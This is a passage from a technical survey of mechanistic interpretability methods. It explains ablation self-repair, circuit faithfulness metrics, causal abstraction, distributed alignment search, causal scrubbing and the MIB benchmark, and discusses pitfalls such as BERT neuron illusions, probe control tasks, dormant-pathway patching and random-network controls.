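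Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary training text and found self-repair in models of various sizes and families. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model calculates its scores. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so normalisation divides it by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, the resulting change is

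$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For example, suppose the right answer's score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score falls by 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21, which is less than half of the head's direct effect. This can happen even if no other head or MLP layer responds.

A small drop in performance after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. Measuring direct effects as well helps, but researchers can't correct every result by 70 per cent. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and that the model sometimes did better without the head. On average the repair was incomplete, so important components often still show up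 in ablation experiments, but they look less important than they are.

### How faithfulness depends on the test

The 87 per cent figure for the indirect-object circuit also depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices in such a test:

- the size of the parts,
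- whether to ablate parts, connections or whole paths,
- the replacement value,
- the token positions,
- whether to restore or corrupt activations, and
- whether to do this inside or outside the circuit.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then kept the indirect-object circuit fixed and varied the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
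|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from other inputs instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions specified in the circuit | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each sentence, instead of comparing averages | Much higher |

When Miller and colleagues ablated connections and kept to the specified token positions, the median score was well over 100 per cent. This worried them because this version of the test most closely matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described.

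The faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before dividing the circuit's by the full model's, or divide for each sentence and then average the results. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 1 and 5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 2 and 4. Both average 3, so dividing the averages gives a faithfulness of 100 per cent. Dividing for each sentence gives 200 per cent and 80 per cent, which average 140 per cent. Scores for individual sentences varied widely in the real experiment too, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model reasonably well on average but not on many single sentences, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

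Miller and colleagues also explained why ACDC, the automated circuit-finding algorithm, had done badly on transformers compiled from known programs when it replaced activations with values from other inputs instead of zeros. One of these programs calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x", and one connection in its transformer carries only information about token positions. This information is the same for every input, so replacing it with the value from another input (resample ablation) changes nothing, while replacing it with zero (zero ablation) destroys it. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. When they changed the answer key to match resample ablation, ACDC and two other algorithms all scored perfectly.

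In their view, a set of prompts has no single correct circuit until the researcher specifies how to ablate the rest of the model. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, while mean ablation suits one who only wants to know how the model picks the right name. Some choices follow from the claim. For example, a researcher who describes a circuit as a set of connections should ablate connections. Other choices need a reason and an exact description. Lan and colleagues add that high patching scores alone don't establish a circuit, and point to statistical tests that also check whether each component is necessary.

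### What each result allows a researcher to claim

These claims apply only to the prompts, metric and replacement values that the researcher tested.

| Result | What the researcher can claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts a property from an activation | The activation contains information about the property | Whether the model uses it |
| Restoring a clean activation brings the behaviour back | This activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour in the corrupted run | Where the information came from, and whether there are other routes |
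| Restoring a clean activation does nothing | This activation is not sufficient by itself | Whether it is needed together with others |
| Inserting a corrupted activation breaks the behaviour | The clean run depends on this activation | Whether it is sufficient by itself |
| Inserting a corrupted activation does nothing | The model can manage without the clean value | Whether a duplicate or self-repair hides its role |
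| Zero ablation breaks the behaviour | The behaviour depends on the component's output in some way | Whether the output carries information specific to the task |
| Mean ablation breaks the behaviour | Information that varies between the averaged prompts matters | What the component does with information they share |
| Path patching changes the output | This connection affects the behaviour | What information it carries |
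| Attribution patching gives a large estimate | The component is worth patching properly | Its actual effect |
| The behaviour survives ablation of everything outside a circuit | The circuit is sufficient under this kind of ablation | Whether it is complete or minimal, and whether it works on each prompt |

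## Two ways of testing whether an algorithm describes a network

A patching experiment can show that an attention head affects the choice between "Mary" and "John", but not that the model follows a particular algorithm, such as listing the names and discarding the one that appears twice. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the intermediate steps of both the algorithm and the network and see whether the results agree.

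Two research traditions have developed tests of whether an algorithm describes a network. Academic researchers in natural language processing (NLP) often write down an algorithm first, then look for its variables in the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order "what-then-where". Researchers who study circuits more often start with heads and neurons, work out what each one does, and assemble an algorithm from the results.

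### Two communities and one word

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the split between these groups and find that people use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, leading from its input to its output,
- any research that describes a network's internals,
- work by the community that grew up around the circuits essays, and
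- all interpretability research, especially on language models.

For example, a probe that detects whether a noun is plural fits the second meaning but not the first, because it doesn't establish a cause. Whether it fits the third depends on who trained it. Some researchers use a stricter version of the first meaning, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone would not qualify, because they are only part of such a path.

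Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish work on circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a classification. Most interpretability research on image models used these maps at the time. The distinction made less sense for language models, because NLP researchers had already been studying neurons, attention patterns and internal representations for several years and had held their first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. When the circuits researchers turned to language in 2021, they brought a different culture but similar methods. Until mid-2023 their community published mostly on blogs and forums, where many NLP researchers never saw the work.

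As a result, people rediscovered existing methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that Nanda's 2022 guide credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. They also describe arguments that resurfaced, including one about how powerful a probe should be. Without careful controls, many early probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify papers by their authors' backgrounds and professional networks, so the boundary between the communities is rough.

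### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. The researcher matches each of the algorithm's intermediate variables to some part of the network. The description is correct if changing a variable has the same effect on the algorithm's answer as the matching change to the network has on the network's answer.

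Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network calculates $(a+b)+c$ and that one of its neurons stores $S = a+b$. The test takes two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the algorithm on the source input (4, 5, 6) and record $S = 9$.
2. Run the algorithm on the base input (1, 2, 3), but replace $S = 3$ with 9. The answer changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.
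3. Run the network on the source input and save the neuron's activation.
4. Run the network on the base input, insert the saved activation, and see whether the network answers 12.

This is called an interchange intervention. It is ordinary activation patching with an exact prediction attached. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer:

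$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\left[\,A_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b) = N_{h \leftarrow h(s)}(b)\,\right]$$

$D$ is a set of pairs, each containing a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. $A$ is the algorithm, $N$ is the network and $h$ is the activation that supposedly stores $S$. The term in square brackets is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If the answers match in 90 of 100 swaps, the accuracy is 90 per cent.

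The choice of pairs matters. Suppose the neuron stores $b+c$ instead, and the network calculates $a+(b+c)$. The swap above would then also give 12 (1 + 11), so this pair can't distinguish the two algorithms. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the first algorithm predicts 12 and the second predicts 15.

A swap tests almost nothing if it shouldn't change the answer. For example, if the source is (2, 1, 8), then $S$ is 3 in both runs and the answer should stay at 6, but it would also stay at 6 if the neuron had no function. For this reason, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which studied models that judge how two sentences are logically related, calculated success rates only from swaps that should change the answer.

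A network can solve its task perfectly and still have imperfect IIA, because it may reach the right answers without following the algorithm. Researchers who train their own network can use the same swaps as training examples, correcting the network whenever it departs from the algorithm. This produces a network with a known structure but doesn't explain an existing network.

### Distributed alignment search

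A variable is often spread over many neurons, and each neuron may carry parts of several variables. Testing neurons one by one would miss such a variable. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) for this problem in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching along a new set of axes (a transformed basis).

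Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activation vectors for the base and source inputs. DAS learns a rotation $R$ and replaces only some of the rotated coordinates:

$$h' = h_b + R^{\top} P R\,(h_s - h_b)$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the coordinates that should hold the variable and sets the others to zero, and $R^{\top}$ rotates the result back. The method starts with a random rotation and adjusts it by gradient descent to bring the network's answers after the swaps closer to the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs left out of training.

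A network with two neurons is enough to show why the rotation helps. Suppose it stores $a+b$ along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ along (−0.8, 0.6), and then adds the two values. With the inputs from before, the results are:

| What the researcher replaces | Activations after the swap | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.6, 4.2) | 6 |
| The first neuron | (0.6, 4.2) | 5.76 |
| The second neuron | (−0.6, 10.8) | 15.24 |
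| Both neurons | (0.6, 10.8) | 15 |
| The direction for $a+b$ | (3.0, 9.0) | 12 |

Only the last swap gives the predicted answer. Someone who tested single neurons would have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't calculate $a+b$.

Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments for two variables: whether two things are equal, and whether one word entails another, as "puppy" entails "dog". They could break the entailment representation down into representations of the individual words, but they could not do this for equality. So even a perfect alignment may leave open whether the network stores the variable itself or the information needed to calculate it.

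The original method also required a manual search for the number of dimensions to replace. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues changed the method to learn this number and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked Alpaca whether a price lay between two limits and compared four algorithms that could produce the answer. Its activations matched an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit. This showed that the approach could work on a model of realistic size. But the task was simple, and the researchers could only find an algorithm they had thought of.

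### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022. The method came out of research on circuits, where Redwood wanted a single procedure that could test almost any hypothesis. Causal scrubbing tests swaps that should leave the network's answer unchanged, whereas interchange interventions mostly test swaps that should change it in a predicted way. For example, if a neuron stores $a+b$, then replacing its activation on (1, 2, 3) with its activation on (3, 0, 8) should still give an answer of 6.

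The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small graph and matches each of its nodes to a part of the network. One of Redwood's examples is a network that supposedly checks whether the first number in its input is greater than 3, checks the same for the second number, and combines the two results with "or". The third number supposedly doesn't matter. The algorithm then works backward from the output:

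1. Choose a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. For each part that matters, pick at random another input on which the hypothesised value is the same. For the first check, (8, 0, 4) would do, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
3. Calculate that part's activation from the new input, and repeat the procedure for everything that feeds into it.
4. For parts that supposedly don't matter, use activations from any random input.
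5. Repeat this for many reference inputs and average the network's performance.

The hypothesis thus determines which activations the procedure may exchange, and the procedure exchanges as many as it can at once. The score is the share of the network's performance that survives:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the correct answers are in random order. If these are 0, 0.3 and 1, the hypothesis recovers 70 per cent.

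Redwood tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The first claim was that three attention heads carry the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. The second and third claims described how these heads get their information. Testing the first and second claims together recovered 88 per cent of performance, testing the first and third recovered 84 per cent, and testing all three recovered only 72 per cent. More specific hypotheses permit more swaps (here, a single run could combine up to 51 different inputs), so errors are more likely to show up. Redwood concluded that the explanation was subtly wrong in several ways.

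The second test was of induction heads in a two-layer model. The usual account, in which a head matches only the current token with an earlier copy, recovered only 35 per cent of performance. When the researchers allowed the head to compare three consecutive tokens and added some other routes for information, the figure rose to 86 per cent.

Redwood described several limitations of causal scrubbing. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can test a swap only if the dataset contains another input with exactly the same hypothesised value, which is a problem for continuous quantities. A false or incomplete hypothesis can also score well, for example one that leaves out the negative name mover heads.

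Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later wrote that its main contribution had been negative results, which persuaded the team to give up interpretability research a few months later. He thought few people had adopted the method because it was somewhat annoying to implement and made explanations look bad, which he considered the fault of the explanations. One of the authors also admitted being confused about how to interpret the scores. Another commenter had better results with toy models, and reported that the explanation of modular addition held up well under a similar test.

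| Approach | What the researcher assumes | Output | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery by patching | A behaviour, pairs of prompts and a metric | A set of components or connections | What the components compute, and effects that appear only when several change together |
| Interchange interventions | An algorithm, and a place in the network for each variable | IIA | Variables stored elsewhere or spread over many neurons |
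| Distributed alignment search | An algorithm, a layer to search, and variables that lie along straight directions | A rotation and its IIA | Variables stored in other ways, and rival algorithms that predict the same answers |
| Causal scrubbing | A hypothesis about which parts matter and what each represents | The share of performance recovered | Confusion between correlated features, and omitted parts that only reduce performance |

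### A common benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that covers both traditions. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding the variables of a given algorithm.

In the circuit part, each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections up to all of them. This keeps the choice of a cut-off from deciding the result. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the connections, one of the two scores is

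$$\int_0^1 \left|\,1 - f(C_k)\,\right| dk$$

A perfect score is 0, and randomly chosen circuits scored about 0.7. The best method overall was a version of attribution patching that takes several small steps instead of one. It scored between 0.00 and 0.22, depending on the task and model.

Exact patching of each connection was less reliable than this approximation. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, exact patching scored 0.02 on GPT-2 Small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, a somewhat larger model. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they used too few examples, because exact patching is slow. They also point out that exact patching tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many change together. The researchers trained one model in the benchmark to contain a specific circuit. On a scale where 1 means perfect recovery of that circuit, the best method scored 0.81,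 random choice 0.44 and exact patching 0.28.

In the variable part, the researchers tested specific hypotheses about how models solve problems. For example, a model that adds two-digit numbers might have a variable for carrying the 1. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry, and 30 + 47 doesn't. Inserting the carry variable from the second sum into the first should therefore change the answer from 42 to 32. The table gives the IIA in the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B for three hypotheses:

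| What the researchers replace | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Carrying the 1 | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 91% | 65% | 83% |
| Selected neurons | 73% | 58% | 80% |
| Selected SAE elements | 65% | 55% | 72% |
| The whole vector | 68% | 45% | 62% |

DAS did best in most of the tests, but it had an advantage because it is the only one of these methods that uses the hypothesised algorithm to construct its features. The others can only choose among existing features. The researchers excluded every example that the model got wrong, so the scores don't help explain the model's mistakes.

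Every method did poorly on carrying, and on another model, Gemma-2 2B, the results were no better than chance. Perhaps these models, like the networks that learned modular addition, don't carry at all. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that the variable may exist in a form that no straight direction captures, and hope that more flexible methods will find it. Later that year, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported that in an open competition on the benchmark, methods that used non-linear functions were substantially better at locating variables.

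### When the map is too flexible

That improvement may not mean the new methods describe the models better. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when researchers replace the rotation in DAS with a more flexible function, which they call the alignment map. This function must be reversible so that researchers can convert the result of a swap back to the network's own activations.

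They proved that, under some further assumptions, if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every possible answer can result from some activation in each layer. The first lets the map identify the input from the activation, like a lookup table. The second ensures that some activation always leads to the answer the algorithm requires, and the map can be built to select it. The high accuracy then comes from the map and is not evidence of how the network works. They call this an extreme form of overfitting.

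They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. A small network received four vectors and decided whether the first two were equal, whether the last two were equal, and whether these two answers matched. When the map was a rotation, the variables were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first two, which seemed to show where the network stores them. That difference disappeared with a flexible map, which was close to perfectly accurate in all three layers. The flexible map also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights.

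The second experiment used the Mary and John task and Pythia, a family of language models. The algorithm has one variable, for the order of the names. A flexible map achieved perfect accuracy on versions of all the models with random weights, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models cannot do the task even when fully trained.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but the most flexible map gave almost perfect results from the start. The rotation's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance, which suggests that the rotation measured something real. But it sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have learned part of the task.

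The theorem doesn't apply when researchers restrict DAS to rotations, but they then need a reason to believe that the network stores its variables along straight directions. There is good evidence that some networks don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because researchers may miss a real variable if they use a rotation and may find one that isn't there if they use a flexible map. They advise choosing between the two case by case, and otherwise examining how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map. NLP researchers had tried similar remedies for probes without settling the question. Lan and colleagues conclude that an audit of an interpretability study should also examine the assumptions that make its explanation meaningful.

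Supporters of causal abstraction can answer that a useful map should work on new cases. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could use limited data to learn one that works on other inputs. Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply, because accuracy was low when they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. The benchmark that Geiger helped lead already includes such a test, since its private examples of the Mary and John task contain names and objects that don't appear in the public data. This makes overfitting easier to detect, but a flexible map might still learn a general rule that the network doesn't use. Running the same method on a network with random weights would help reveal that.

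Christopher Potts, who worked on much of the research on causal abstraction, published a more general defence, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a month after Sutter and colleagues' paper. He accepts that current approaches may not deliver the insights people need, but regards this as a reason to look for better ones. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, which should make them easier to understand than living things. He also wants the field to invest more in deep theory. His essay doesn't discuss the theorem, so it offers no rule for choosing how flexible a map should be.

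### What an explanation has to do

Philosophers have long emphasised that good explanations identify causal mechanisms, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite psychological studies in which people preferred such explanations. They add that a complete causal account of a complicated system would be too long to be useful, so an explanation has to leave things out. Causal abstraction is one way to decide what to leave out. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on large models as a search for approximate causal abstractions, in which the algorithm and the network agree closely but not perfectly. How closely they must agree depends on how the researcher wants to use the explanation.

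In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that an explanation should be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, explain how each step causes the next, and be falsifiable. An unrestricted alignment map fails the last requirement, because almost no result could count against the algorithm. Causal scrubbing can produce evidence against a hypothesis, as it did when the simple account of induction heads scored 35 per cent. But Redwood treats every explanation as open to revision, so a hypothesis that passes today may fail when someone proposes a more specific one.

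The two traditions now share much of their theory and many of their methods. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes activation patching, circuit analysis, causal scrubbing, DAS, SAEs and steering in a single mathematical language. NLP researchers still make more use of linguistics and formal language theory, while the circuits community has paid more attention to how abilities emerge during training. But people from both groups increasingly work together. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, and Iván Arcuschin, who worked on the hybrid reasoning model, both helped create the 2025 benchmark, which the workshop used for its competition that year.

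## How convincing findings turn out to be false

A wrong explanation can pass many of the tests described so far. For example, Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to match an algorithm almost perfectly to networks with random weights. Simpler and more common methods can mislead in other ways. Their measurements are usually correct, but researchers can misinterpret them.

### One neuron with three meanings

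In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the texts that most strongly activate individual neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They ran about 164,000 questions from the website Quora through the model and looked at neuron 221 in the last layer. The questions that activated it most included several about the meaning of songs, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles.

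The Wikipedia sentences that most activated the same neuron began with dates and described historical events, while the top sentences from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and mislabeled the neuron.

To find out how common this was, the team asked two annotators per set whether sets of ten sentences had a pattern. The annotators did not know which sets contained random sentences.

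| What the annotators saw | Number of sets | Sets in which both found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The top ten sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| The top ten sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were real, since random sentences rarely had them. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, so a pattern in a neuron's top examples is weak evidence that the neuron has a meaning of its own.

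Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours with a common topic. The datasets also occupy different regions, so the topic at the far end of a direction differs between them. By analogy, many people in the far north of Italy speak German and some in the far north of Finland herd reindeer, but "north" doesn't mean speaking German or herding reindeer. The annotators also contributed, since some reported patterns more readily than others. One reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 directions.

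Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The team checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In any one dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with about 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent showed it in all four datasets, but that is still far more than would show it in all four by chance.

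Testing the label on a second dataset would have exposed the error, and comparing the neuron with random directions would have shown that the pattern was weak evidence. The study covered only BERT's summary vector for each sentence, mostly in the last layer, so the exact rates may not apply to other models or to SAEs. Reading top examples also can't reveal the cases a feature misses. Lan and colleagues therefore recommend checking an SAE feature's recall, which is the share of relevant texts on which it is active.

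### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe may identify nouns and verbs with 97 per cent accuracy even if the model does not represent parts of speech, because the probe can learn the task from its labelled training examples. If the activations encode only which word the model is processing, a powerful enough probe can memorise that "cat" is usually a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always count as a preposition, for example. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then defined

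$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with low selectivity can memorise almost anything, so its success on the real task says little about the model. They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
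| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Judged only on the real task, the three probes look equally good. On a task about sentence structure, the larger neural network did slightly better with random rules (93.0 per cent) than with real grammar (92.3 per cent). Dropout, the usual way to limit a probe's power, didn't reliably help, but reducing the number of hidden units did.

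Low selectivity may also affect the mistakes a probe makes. The larger neural-network probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although it counts as singular there. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe had combined two clues, the final "s" and the word being part of a name, instead of reading a distinction present in ELMo's representations.

A control task can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based probe got 74.48 per cent of the random labels right, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, which contradicted the study's other evidence. The researchers questioned the assumption that success on random labels is due entirely to the probe.

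The control also has to test for the specific shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. In one control, the researchers gave all activations at the same position the same random label. In another, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had detected more than position.

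### Patching through a dormant pathway

Interventions are supposed to show what a model uses, but patching a single direction can create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

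The third unit carries the signal. The first unit also contains $x$, but it is disconnected, meaning the output doesn't depend on it. The second unit is dormant. It is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5. In the plane of the first two units, the original activation is (1, 0) and the new one is (5, 0). The researcher patches only the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along it, so the patch adds

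$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \times \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (2, 2)$$

and the activation becomes (3, 2). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first two units together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
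| The diagonal direction | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The disconnected unit's value differs between the inputs. The diagonal direction works because it moves that difference into the dormant unit, which stays at 0 in normal operation.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. In the Mary and John task, some heads send the name movers a position signal, which determines whether they avoid the first or the second name. The team used DAS to search the MLP part of layer 8 for a direction that carries this signal, although the original study of the circuit had found no significant role for that layer. They also searched the residual stream just after it, which the signal has to pass through. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the preference, and a larger one reverses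 it.

| What they patched | MLP part of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that should have no effect | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, even though patching the whole activation slightly helped the model give the right answer. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. This illusion can arise in MLP layers because many of their dimensions are disconnected from the output. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP layer reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect the output.

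The same mechanism may explain why earlier researchers could change a fact in a model, such as the location of a landmark, by slightly editing the weights of a layer that did not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit doesn't prove that a researcher has found where the model stores the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had helped develop DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the earlier team had trained and evaluated its directions, but they thought the examples had moved the field forward.

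The tiny network shows why the definition is hard to settle. The hidden activation along the diagonal direction is $x/\sqrt{2}$, and the output depends on that direction with a weight of $\sqrt{2}$. Their product is $x$, so the diagonal accounts for the whole output and the remaining directions cancel out. Someone using these rotated coordinates could call the diagonal genuine and the original account an illusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are artificial in this example. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

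They also admit that an MLP layer could contain two signals that normally cancel. They consider this implausible as a general explanation, because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate. The dispute is therefore partly about whether components are the right units for dividing up a network. As a precaution, a researcher can still patch the whole component, and also repeat the original patch without the disconnected part of the direction. If the effect disappears in either test, the claim that the model normally uses that direction needs more evidence.

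### Results that survive without training

In 2009 neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for them, and so found places in the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the term "dead salmon" to interpretability methods that return an explanation of a system known to have no relevant mechanism. A network with random weights is a convenient test case, since it has learned nothing.

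In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran an early version of this test on saliency maps, randomising the weights of networks, and found that some maps still looked plausible. This can happen if a map mostly traces the edges in a picture, because an outline of a dog looks like a good explanation of the answer "dog" whatever the network does. In 2025 Heap and colleagues reported that SAEs find apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers. A random network still gives the same word similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word even though the network has learned nothing about it.

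*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ networks with random weights, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

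The researchers tried this on probes that predict whether a film review is positive from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Comparing the probes only with guessing would therefore have overstated the effect of BERT's training. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

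### Whether random networks are too strict a control

An untrained network preserves much of the structure of its input, including which words appear and often their order. If a review contains the word "terrible", a probe may be able to detect the word in an untrained network and correctly predict that the review is negative. A trained model that represents sentiment could then fail a test that compares it with the untrained network, because the probe succeeds on both.

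Hewitt and Liang had already found a case like this. Their larger neural-network probe identified parts of speech with 97.0 per cent accuracy from the second layer of ELMo and 97.1 per cent from an untrained network. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. But the probe's selectivity was 8.8 on ELMo and 1.6 on the untrained network. The probe had relied much more on recognising individual words in the untrained network, while ELMo had made the parts of speech available in another way.

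*The Dead Salmons* accepts that failing the test doesn't mean the information is missing. It recommends that researchers report how much the trained network adds to a random one. In one example, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of the language model Pythia-160m. The random network for comparison kept the trained word vectors but had randomised layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was statistically clear. So the model's layers add geographical information, but a large part of what the probe found was already in the word vectors.

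The objection is therefore right about one kind of claim. Comparing the probe with random guessing is enough to support the claim that an activation contains information about sentiment, but to claim that the model has learned to compute sentiment, researchers need to show that the probe does better on the trained network than on a random one. In Li and colleagues' Othello study, non-linear probes passed this test by a wide margin.

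Researchers can also use a less drastic control, such as randomising one layer, rotating the activations, shuffling the labels or using an earlier checkpoint from training. Each control preserves different information, so the choice depends on which alternative explanation they want to rule out. Some require only one extra run of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls random-network testing a low bar, since an explanation can pass the test and still be only one of several that fit the trained network.

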